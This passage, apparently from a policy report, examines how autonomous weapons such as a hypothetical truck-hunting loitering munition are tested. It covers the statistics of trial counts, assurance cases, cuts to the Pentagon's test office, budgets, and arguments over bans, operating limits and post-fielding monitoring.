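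The team could work so fast because before each flight it had to show only that the safety trips and the pilots would catch a mistake, not that the AI was safe. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI independently, and the engineers left the safety trips unchanged while they rewrote the software underneath. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every flight therefore counted as low risk, or no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

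The team also increased the difficulty in steps, starting with defensive manoeuvres. In the later nose-to-nose passes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

The pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging but weak statistical evidence. The software kept changing over the 21 flights, but even if it had stayed the same, 21 successes would show only that it fails less than about 13% of the time. The AI also had only to outmanoeuvre a known opponent, without having to decide who the opponent was.

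In test flights of autonomous air intercepts, engineers often simulate the sensor data and sometimes the target, as New Atlas explains in *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. In one series of flights, an AI used a real infrared sensor to follow a real T-38 jet and carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Integrating the AI and testing it on the ground took three months, and a safety pilot was aboard every flight. Even if none of the AI's attempts failed, 27 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of about one in ten.

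A parallel series added an AI agent from another company and tested stronger built-in safety rules to keep an aircraft within limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's new jet drones, crashed shortly after take-off with no pilot aboard to take over. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A safety review traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the autopilot was a new design for this prototype. The type had first flown in August 2025, so either the tests missed the fault for more than seven months or the fault was not yet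 present.

By May 21, the company had changed the software, reviewed the accident with the Air Force and resumed flights. In June the Air Force cleared its first drones of this kind for production (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*).

Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force said the response to the crash supported a policy of accepting risk in testing "instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense. This is reasonable for an autopilot, since crashing an empty drone in the desert does little harm. But while testers would notice a crash, they could miss an autonomous weapon picking the right target for the wrong reason, because nothing would visibly go wrong.

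### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Its writers start with a main claim, divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test, and explain how the evidence supports them. They should also list possible objections, which engineers call defeaters, and answer them. For the munition, part of the case might look like this:

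| Claim about the April release | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| It never dives outside the search area | Model checking, tests of the monitor | Jamming that falsifies its position |
| It rarely mistakes other vehicles for army trucks | 299 live flights, a million simulated ones | Vehicles unlike those in the tests |
| The simulator matches reality | 50 missions flown both ways | Wet mud, new camouflage |
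| The update broke nothing else | Regression tests, change impact analysis | A delay that the analysis missed |

The experts who assessed the reactor software at Sizewell B combined evidence in much this way to support a figure that the tests alone could not. An assurance case can therefore justify more than any single method does, and it also shows where evidence is missing. In the table, the second claim depends heavily on the third, so the million simulated flights are weak evidence if the simulator models mud incorrectly.

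If the army is 95% confident in each of the four claims, its confidence that all four hold could be as low as 80%. With 20 claims, the figure would be 36% if the doubts were independent, and it could be lower if they were not. Engineers often cannot justify a specific number for each claim. The Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to assess when it rests on subjective judgements, and that a large case takes a long time to write and maintain. The maker usually knows the system best, but also wants the weapon approved.

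Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented test practices and concluded that the main weakness is in the argument from test results to behaviour in the field. Tests can satisfy every formal requirement and still not justify that inference. The review covered AI agents that plan, use tools and remember earlier work, which differ from the munition's classifier. But the case for the munition has the same weakness, because it infers behaviour in war from behaviour on a test range.

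Richard and colleagues think "safe to use" is too broad a claim, but an army might be able to defend a narrower one, such as "fewer than one unintended engagement in 100 missions over open farmland, by day, with the April release". They also suggest that the evidence should expire under stated conditions and that a named person should take responsibility for the remaining doubt. For the munition, the evidence could expire when the classifier is retrained or the enemy adopts new camouflage. The farmland claim would need 299 live missions without an unintended engagement. These would take a month, so the evidence would be complete just as the May release replaced the April one.

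## How do military budgets and deadlines limit testing?

Statistically, an army may need 2,995 trials, but the number it flies depends on how much money was set aside years earlier for ranges, crews, targets and munitions. In American programmes, much of that money comes from the weapon's own budget. The most realistic tests also come near the end of a programme, when it is often already late.

### What a trial uses up

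The US Navy's AARGM-ER, a missile that homes in on enemy radars, shows how hard it can be to find a suitable test site. Its range and functions exceed what most American sites can handle, so testers have to coordinate several sites, according to FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports*. Only one of three tests in the 2025 fiscal year succeeded. In another, the test site's safety staff terminated the missile after its release. A failed trial costs about as much as a successful one, and fixing the fault requires more trials.

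Testing autonomous weapons requires extra precautions and equipment. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) point out in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that test crews can no longer rely on the operator's common sense to keep a range safe. The weapon's software probably still contains major bugs during development, so the range may need a larger closed area and a dependable way to end a flight from the ground. The team also needs instruments that record what the software detected and why it selected an action, and people to check that the training images are labeled correctly.

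The military has to pay for much of this before it has a finished weapon to test. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that testers rely on the weapon programmes for money and have none of their own to invest in tools (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2025). A small programme may therefore go without a good simulator. A central Pentagon office funds new test equipment, but its projects must meet the needs of more than one service. The services also struggle to hire people with the right digital skills, because private companies pay more.

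### Why testing comes last

A realistic operational test needs weapons close to the final product and troops trained to use them. The Pentagon has traditionally run the first such test with weapons from a small, early production batch, so production has already begun when the results arrive. If development is running late by then, the test period is almost the only part of the schedule left to shorten.

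Suppose the army reserves the last ten months before fielding for tests of its munition. If the design runs six months late and the fielding date does not move, four months remain, enough for about 1,200 trials at ten a day. If all of them succeed, they show a failure rate below 1 in 400, but the army wanted 1 in 1,000. Overspending on the design also reduces testing. If the designers spend $60 million of the $150 million set aside for tests, the army can afford only 1,800 trials, which would show a failure rate below 1 in 600 if all succeeded.

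A programme can also postpone operational testing until after fielding begins. The Navy planned to declare AARGM-ER ready for initial use early in the 2027 fiscal year, and the Pentagon's test office did not expect the operational test to start before then.

Test budgets have long been under pressure. In 2004 the head of the US Navy set a goal of cutting test costs by 20%. CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, looked for ways to do this and suggested testing more thoroughly during development, when changes cost less. That saves money over the whole programme, but the manager has to spend more in the early years, when the same budget is also paying for the design.

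### When tests cost more than the weapons

Published figures for testing's share of a programme's cost are scattered and mostly old. *How much testing is enough?*, an article published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that testing took less than 1% of programme costs for one Army project, the Ground Combat Vehicle, and 4% for another, the Joint Common Missile. Missile tests generally destroy the missile, and it takes many firings to reach statistical confidence.

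In slides from 2011, the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) looked at operational tests alone and found that they took an unusually large share of the budget mainly when the programme itself was cheap. Another major cause was the cost of ranges and of weapons used up in trials. DOT&E's dividing line between a low and a high share was only 0.5% of the cost of acquiring the weapon. One slide, from the early 1990s, put the cost of live-fire tests on the C-17, a large transport aircraft, at the price of one plane's tail.

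Cheap munitions are very different. If an army flies n trials and buys N munitions at a price c, and each trial costs r on top of the munition, testing costs (n/N) × (1 + r/c) times as much as the whole fleet. Suppose $30,000 of the example munition's $50,000 trial pays for the munition and $20,000 for everything else. For a fleet of 5,000 and one full campaign of 2,995 trials, the price of the munition makes this difference:

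| Price of one munition | Cost of the fleet | Cost of the trials | Trials as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $1.5 billion | $958 million | 64% |
| $30,000 | $150 million | $150 million | 100% |
| $3,000 | $15 million | $69 million | 459% |

A cheaper munition lowers the cost of the fleet much more than the cost of the trials, because the range, crew and target vehicles needed for the trials cost the same as before.

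Armies tend to buy cheap weapons in large numbers, which spreads the cost of testing over more units. For 100,000 munitions at $3,000 each, one full test campaign costs 23% as much as the munitions. Each software release that needs a full campaign adds another 23%, so twelve such releases in a year would cost almost three times as much as the munitions.

The harm from an unintended engagement does not fall with the price of the weapon. With the same warhead, a $3,000 munition that hits a bus kills as many people as a $300,000 one. An official who compares the cost of testing with the price of the weapon will easily be misled into concluding that the tests are excessive.

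The Pentagon is also trying to buy cheaper weapons. In May 2026 its research chief, Emil Michael, told the Senate that the company Castelion was developing hypersonic missiles for less than $500,000 each, compared with $50 million for those the Pentagon buys today, according to The Cipher Brief. Once the missile passes its tests, the Pentagon intends to order at least 500 a year. At $500,000 each, the missiles for 2,995 test firings would cost about $1.5 billion and equal six years of purchases at 500 a year. Castelion's missile does not necessarily choose its own targets, but the calculation would be the same for one that did at that price.

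### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run most trials themselves, while DOT&E approves the plans for operational tests of major programmes, judges whether the tests were adequate, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

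On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end all contractor support within seven days. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). In his memorandum, Hegseth argued that the office did redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery.

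The office had filled 106 of its 126 authorised civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Military Times put the number of civilians before the order at 82. The office therefore lost fewer people than posts, but still well over half of its civilian staff.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined what followed and listed the authorised civilian posts by area:

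| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to 89, so they leave out 37 of the 126 posts. Some of the missing posts may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times reported that one directorate handled emerging technologies, which probably included autonomous weapons. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 posts, mostly in space and cyber. The land area, which would presumably cover an army's loitering munition, had regained only one post.

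The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, after ranging from 237 to 266 between 2021 and 2024. Staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Other counts differ, with Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, putting the earlier total at 251, while Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* puts the new list at 152. By GAO's figures, the office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the staff cuts, almost six just after them and nearly four by early 2026.

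The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the military services skip some of the usual steps to field a weapon sooner. In February 2026, the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects using this route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E staff feared that the services might use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 still requires tests of autonomous weapons that take this route, but DOT&E may not be overseeing those tests.

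DOT&E's remaining staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in their expertise, so somebody with no background in jamming might have to judge whether the example munition's jamming trials were realistic. The staff also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months when contractor support ended.

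GAO reported a higher risk, but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a defect the test office had missed. That is only mildly reassuring, since barely a year had passed and a smaller office is also less likely to document such a defect. The services' own testers may still find most faults. Mark Cancian, a former Pentagon official who worked with the test office, said in t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert* that the cut would not make effective testing ineffective, but that some problems might go unnoticed until combat.

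The projected saving of $300 million a year would pay for two full test campaigns for the example munition. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that later costs will far exceed the saving. One expensive fault could cost more than a year's saving. The cost of flight tests for the American interceptor with a design problem rose by about $760 million, or two and a half years of the saving. But that happened while DOT&E still had its full staff, so more staff alone would not guarantee that testers find such problems before production.

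Congress has pushed back, with limited effect. The defence policy act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, according to a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released in August. ArcaMax reported that the 2026 spending agreement set aside $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including the office, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. Lawmakers also wanted a report on the effects of the cut within 60 days, but had not received it by May 2026. The administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft.

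### Test reports leave public view

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports to readers with a military access card. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

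If a report lists the conditions in which a missile fails, an enemy who reads it can try to create them. But the watchdog group POGO has put an archive of the old reports online, so foreign governments can still read those. The restriction will matter more for future reports, which outsiders may never see.

Greg Williams of POGO argues that the restriction breaks two laws, one from 1983 that calls for unclassified annual reports and one from 2011 that requires the office to post them online. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that the Pentagon restore the reports.

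These reports were one of the public's two main sources on how major weapons perform. The other is GAO's yearly assessment, but earlier in 2026 defence officials blocked the release of GAO's annual F-35 report for the first time in more than 20 years. The public could learn that F-35 updates often made the software less stable because the test office published that finding in reports like the ones now behind the login. If a future update made an autonomous weapon's software less stable, voters and most researchers would probably not learn of it from the Pentagon.

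### A budget request for $55 billion

While the test office shrank, the Pentagon asked for far more money for autonomous weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops, tests and fields drones and other uncrewed systems in large numbers, had $225 million in the 2026 fiscal year. The request for 2027, as Senator Joni Ernst noted at the May hearing, was about $55 billion, more than 240 times as much. Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than it had expected when it wrote Directive 3000.09.

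By the end of November 2026, Congress had enacted none of this increase. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes an additional $3 billion. Nearly all the rest of the request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. The administration's reconciliation request includes $53.6 billion for drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Added to the $1 billion, that equals the $54.6 billion Ernst mentioned.

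Congress seems unlikely to provide that much money this way. The House's budget plan allows about $60 billion over ten years for all of defence, while the administration wants $350 billion, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate has not adopted a plan, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

IBTimes UK reported in *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* that none of the 12 annual spending bills for 2027 was law by November 30. A stopgap law continues the previous year's funding until December 11 and generally bars new programmes and faster production. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that senators expected another stopgap to run until February or March. Such delays also shorten tests. If a 300-day test campaign planned for October has to wait until April, it will finish in late January, well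 into the next fiscal year.

The published totals do not show how much of the $55 billion would go to testing. At 4%, the share for the Joint Common Missile, testing would get $2.2 billion. That would cover 14 full campaigns at $150 million each, so one munition with a full campaign for every monthly software release would use most of it in a year. A 1% share would cover three campaigns.

A smaller budget might not ease the problem. Michael said in Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* that without the reconciliation money, the Pentagon might favour cheap autonomous weapons over more sophisticated ones. Cheap weapons cost the most to test relative to their price.

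### Does testing cause the delay?

Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025, when he announced a new system for buying weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. Troops who wait for a better weapon fight with a worse one, and some may die as a result. Former officials who criticised the cut to the test office conceded that it could get weapons to troops sooner, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

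A delay can also harm civilians. Suppose the munition's current release attacks the wrong thing once in 200 missions, and the maker expects a new release to do so only once in 1,000. If the army fires 500 a month, each month of waiting would cause two additional unintended engagements, so a ten-month delay would cause 20.

But the new release may be worse. If it fails once in 50 missions, it adds 7.5 unintended engagements a month, or 75 if the army takes ten months to notice. On these figures, skipping the tests does less harm on average than a ten-month campaign if the chance of a bad release is below about 21%. But one month of tests does less harm than either, unless that chance is below about 3%. In that month, about 300 trials would almost certainly expose a release that fails once in 50 missions, and the delay would lead to only two unintended engagements. The argument for speed therefore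 supports shortening some test campaigns but gives little reason to drop them.

GAO's 2025 report disputes the assumption that testing makes weapons late. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in tests, but the report compares testing to a canary in a coal mine, which warns of a danger that was already there. Programmes begin with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in its tests. When the tests reveal faults that nobody had allowed for, costs rise and schedules slip. With fewer tests, the faults would remain until troops discovered them.

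Major American programmes now expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in 2019. A 300-day test campaign would be about 7% of that time, so cutting it entirely would not make such a programme fast. For software updates, however, testing is the main cause of delay when the maker needs a month to write a release and the army needs ten months to test it.

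GAO also criticises how the Pentagon tests. Air Force officials told its auditors that testers had historically withheld findings until the final report was signed, which delayed repairs. The auditors want testers to join a programme while it is still planning what to buy, and to test in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of their 13 recommendations and partly with five, but according to Warren and Norcross, it had carried out none of them by August 2026. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its ranges and equipment, which fits the auditors' advice, but also to reduce oversight of tests.

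### How other states pay for testing

Britain's Ministry of Defence pays a company, QinetiQ, to run many of its test ranges under a contract from 2003. In 2025 the ministry extended the contract by five years, to 2033, for about £1.5 billion. A long contract keeps ranges open between programmes, so a small project does not have to pay to set one up. The total covers many kinds of testing and training, so it does not show how much the ministry spends on autonomous weapons.

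Ukraine does much of its testing in combat. In July 2025 Brave1, a government-backed organisation that supports arms makers, invited foreign companies to send their weapons for trials at the front. Each company trains the troops online, and the troops report how its weapon performed. This gives quick results against a real enemy, and the maker bears part of the cost. But a unit under fire can tell whether a drone reached its target much more easily than it can tell what else the drone attacked. There is little public information about what these trials cost or how carefully anyone records unintended engagements.

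China publishes almost no specific figures on what it spends testing weapons. Its 2019 defence white paper put equipment at about 41% of military spending in 2017, but that category combined testing with research, purchases, repairs and storage. Outsiders cannot tell from such figures whether China tests its autonomous weapons more or less than the United States.

### Keeping up with a rival

Michael, an official who was arguing for faster work, told the Senate that the United States led China in AI by six to 12 months. His estimate concerns AI in general more than weapons. If it is roughly right, a 300-day test campaign would use up all of a six-month lead and most of a 12-month one.

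Suppose two rival states can each test a new munition for one month or for ten. If both take ten months, neither gains an advantage and both field a better-tested weapon. But if one takes one month while the other takes ten, the first is the only one with the new munition for nine months. Each state knows how long its own tests take but can see very little of the other's testing. If each assumes the other will test for only one month, both will do so, even if both would have preferred the longer tests.

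Fielding a weapon first helps only if it works. A missile that succeeds in one test out of three gives its owner little advantage, however early it arrives. But an enemy that changes its camouflage every three months will have done so three times during a ten-month test campaign, so some results from the longer tests may apply only to camouflage that is no longer in use.

A state can also finish the same number of trials sooner by using ten ranges at once, but it then has to staff the nine extra ranges and pay for them between test campaigns.

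## Should these weapons be fielded when testing cannot settle how they behave?

After ten months of flawless trials, the army could claim that its munition attacks the wrong thing in fewer than one mission in 1,000 under similar conditions. Whether to use it in a war also depends on how much risk an army may impose on other people. Some people who accept that testing is incomplete would ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, while others would allow them only in conditions like those of the tests. A third group would field them after careful testing and watch for mistakes, and a fourth would field them early and learn in combat which ones work.

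### The case for a ban

International law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, which nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) derives a ban from that rule, roughly in these steps:

1. The people who launch an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they cannot leave that judgement to a machine.
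2. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon does not choose its exact target, or the time and place of the strike. That person must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.
3. Nobody can do this for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot understand, predict and explain.
4. Using such a weapon amounts to "blind firing", so a treaty should ban it.

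The ICRC considers weapons that use machine learning likely to be unpredictable in this sense, and is more concerned about those that keep learning after activation. The example munition does not learn in flight, but a strict version of the ban would still cover it, because engineers cannot tell from the classifier's numbers why a bus gets a high truck score.

Campaigners welcomed the proposal when the ICRC first made it in 2021. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* called it a very significant step. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* also praised the plan to regulate weapons the ban would leave legal.

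The argument depends on how much prediction the third step requires. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" and gives no number. It also doubts that a commander could rely on probabilities to direct a complex swarm, yet a sample of test flights can provide only probabilities. Gunners also rely on probabilities, since they know only how their shells tend to scatter. A supporter of the ban can answer that the gunner has at least chosen the point around which the shells fall. An operator who knows that a munition has a failure rate of one in 1,000 still doesn't know which vehicle in the search area it will hit when it fails.

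### Nobody tests soldiers exhaustively either

Opponents of a ban can reply that armies already fight with weapons and people whose behaviour nobody has fully tested. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, concede that testers can try even a conventional weapon in only a fraction of the settings where troops may use it. Crewed weapons also depend on software that may still contain errors after testing. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites figures suggesting that rigorous testing has in some cases cut coding errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. Even at the lower rate, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 would contain at least 2,000 errors.

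People can make fatal mistakes even when a weapon system gives them correct information. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the officers, who were under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a warplane diving towards them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cites the case in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) to show that human supervision does not guarantee reliable use.

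This reply rebuts any demand for complete testing. It does not fully answer the ICRC's complaint that the operator never judges the particular attack. The Vincennes crew judged their attack badly, but investigators could ask them what they had believed and why. The reply also depends on the assumption that a fleet of machines fails in much the same way as a group of people.

### One fault in every copy

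Scharre, a researcher at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably present in every weapon of that type, whereas thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

Two forces can have the same average error rate but very different risks of making many errors at once. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each attack one vehicle, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of choosing the wrong one. The expected number of errors is one, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. Now suppose 1,000 munitions work perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when a mixture of wet snow and low sun makes each of them attack a wrong vehicle. If the army launches them all on a random day, the expected number of errors is still one, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 errors.

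The failure probability per use is the same in both cases, so a commander cannot learn about the bad day from that figure. The test campaign may also miss it, because ten missions a day for 300 days have only a 26% chance of including such a day. The munition would therefore have a 74% chance of passing without a failure, whereas the calculation behind the 2,995 missions gives a weapon this unreliable only a 5% chance.

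Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. The Army trained all its Patriot crews to trust the same software, and a wrong entry in shared intelligence can send many pilots to the same building. But a pilot who finds a market where the map shows a depot may still turn away, and identical software lacks that kind of variation. However, a repair to shared software reaches every copy, while an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one.

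Identical software therefore matters mainly because it makes the worst disaster larger. That is a stronger argument for limiting how many copies an army uses at once than for banning the weapon. If the army launched 50 munitions and waited to learn what they hit before sending more, the worst case would be 50 errors instead of 1,000. It could also divide its launches between two classifiers from different makers, though it would have to test both, and they might still make some of the same mistakes. Scharre does not call for a ban. He wants armed forces to weigh the risk against the military advantage and to keep a person in the decision whenever possible.

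### Using a weapon only where it passed its tests

An army could instead use the munition only in conditions like those of its tests. The assurance case makes a narrow claim about the April release over open farmland by day, and the army would permit use only within those limits. It would not use the munition at night, near a town or with the May release.

The ICRC wants limits on every autonomous weapon that it would not ban. It would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and would restrict how long a weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of attacks it makes. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians altogether. As far as possible, a person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, and a weapon that does not allow this should destroy or disable itself.

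Many weapons in service already have limits like these. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx ship gun engages only objects that are on course to hit the ship and flying within a set range of speeds. Air defence crews also load civilian flight paths into their systems and mark zones where it is safe to fire. SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries.

Scharre compares four ways to attack enemy radars and shows what limits on time and area can achieve. Suppose each weapon has the same fault and mistakes friendly or civilian equipment for an enemy radar:

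| Weapon | Who approves each target | Time it has to find a wrong target | Wrong targets before someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | The operator | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | Nobody | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone with a remote operator (hypothetical) | The operator | Minutes for each missile | One |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Nobody | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

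The last column describes a single weapon. If an army launches 100 Harpys and one makes a mistake, the army may be unable to recall the other 99 to stop them from making the same mistake.

A smaller search area reduces the chance that the truck-hunting munition will encounter something it cannot recognise, although it does not make the classifier more accurate. Suppose old army trucks in civilian hands are scattered at random, with an average of one per 50 square kilometres. A search area of 10 square kilometres has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and an area of 100 square kilometres has an 86% chance.

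The ICRC's full list of limits would rule out most uses of this munition and come close to banning weapons that target vehicles on land. The ICRC warns that a weapon searching for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Purpose-built army trucks are easier to distinguish, but the limits would still keep the munition from flying over farmland where people were farming.

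### Which limits can an enemy break?

An enemy can do little to affect a timer inside the munition. A map boundary is more vulnerable because jamming can make the munition miscalculate its position, although other sensors can help detect the error. Engineers can build both limits into the weapon and test them in advance.

A limit that depends on what other people do is much weaker. The army may find a valley empty in the morning, and refugees may arrive before it launches munitions at noon. The enemy can also deliberately park its trucks beside a market. The ICRC accepts that changes like these could invalidate a commander's judgement before the weapon strikes, so it wants weapons limited to small areas and short flights.

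Humans can supervise an autonomous weapon only while its radio link works. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which asks Congress to require human involvement in decisions to use lethal force, observes that armies most need autonomy where they cannot communicate. Jamming, for example, gives an army a reason to switch to autonomous mode but prevents anyone from stepping in when the software fails. The software may also be at its most fragile in these conditions.

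A designer can make the weapon stop when the link fails. According to published details that SIPRI cites, Israel's Trophy system does this when it protects an uncrewed vehicle. But then the enemy can switch off the protection by jamming the link. That might be acceptable for an uncrewed vehicle, but few navies would choose this design for a ship with 300 sailors.

A limit on software changes benefits the enemy when the army respects it. An army that keeps the tested April release cannot adapt to new camouflage, but updating the classifier requires new tests. The permission to use the munition expires in either case.

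Limits are therefore most reliable where targets are distinctive and civilians are rare. No civilian object moves like a missile flying at a ship, and the ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect a type of military submarine. Limits are least reliable when the targets are vehicles in populated areas. They would still help there if the army abandoned the mission whenever it could not confirm that they held, but commanders in a hard-fought war would often be reluctant to do that.

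### Testing first and watching afterwards

Regan and Davidovic defend fielding AI weapons despite incomplete testing. They argue that a state may arm itself to protect its people, but must prepare in ways that reduce the risk of unjust wars and unjust killing. It should therefore test an AI weapon rigorously before fielding it. Because the range of possible scenarios is "immense, if not infinite", the state may still have to accept some chance of failure, and should design the weapon to fail without causing harm. It should also repeat some tests when the weapon moves to a new environment, and decide when changes amount to a new weapon.

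They also want testers to compare the weapon with the alternatives. If soldiers who steer munitions by video link hit the wrong vehicle once in 200 missions, a munition that does so once in 1,000 would spare civilians, even though nobody has tested it in every situation. This argument is strong if both figures come from similar missions. The comparison can also count against autonomy, because the ICRC points out that the law may require a commander to choose a weapon that a person can still stop, if that is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

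They also propose fielding the weapon gradually, citing hospitals, which let trainee doctors do riskier work without supervision as they gain experience. The army might first use the munition over an empty desert, then over farmland by day, and only later near roads that civilians use. But success in the desert is only weak evidence of how the munition will behave near roads with buses on them, so each step needs its own tests.

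States that cannot see each other's testing may not have the patience for this. Regan and Davidovic worry that AI makes the problem worse, because a weapon's abilities then depend on software that outsiders cannot observe. They suggest that states publish how they test these weapons, without revealing technical details, and avoid talk of an arms race. In 2026 the Pentagon did roughly the opposite by restricting access to its test reports.

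Tests before fielding will miss some failures. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, considers what an army owes civilians after the first such failure. In a hypothetical case, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month of operations because the software misreads a local clothing pattern from one particular angle. The army had tested the drone on typical clothing from the region, but not from that angle. Several platoons report similar incidents.

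Kwik accepts that the first deaths may be a genuine accident, since nobody could have known about the fault. But after those deaths the army can know about it, and the spirit of the laws of war then requires it to take all feasible steps to prevent a repeat. Commanders should report failures and look out for warnings from other units, and reviewers should reopen their assessment of the weapon. Kwik presents this as good practice rather than a binding legal duty, and assumes the army acts in good faith and has already done the tests the law requires.

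The plan depends on how reliably unintended engagements are reported. Suppose the army fires 500 munitions a month and a hidden fault causes one unintended engagement in every 500 missions, or about one a month. If every case is reported, the army can ground the munition after the first. If only one case in five is reported, the first report will take five months on average. By then the army will have issued several new software releases and may not know which of them have the fault.

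An army may also be slow to recognise that separate failures are connected. Kwik notes that critics have accused militaries of being too quick to call incidents accidents when flawed targeting practices were to blame. A platoon that sees one strange failure may put it down to bad luck. Only someone who collects the reports from every platoon can see that the failures all involve the same pattern of cloth.

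### The GAO survey of October 2026

A GAO survey published on October 14, 2026 gives some evidence on whether the Pentagon is prepared to monitor its AI systems after fielding them. It covered officials working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and other tools for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Three of the ten officials did not know whether their system would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI.

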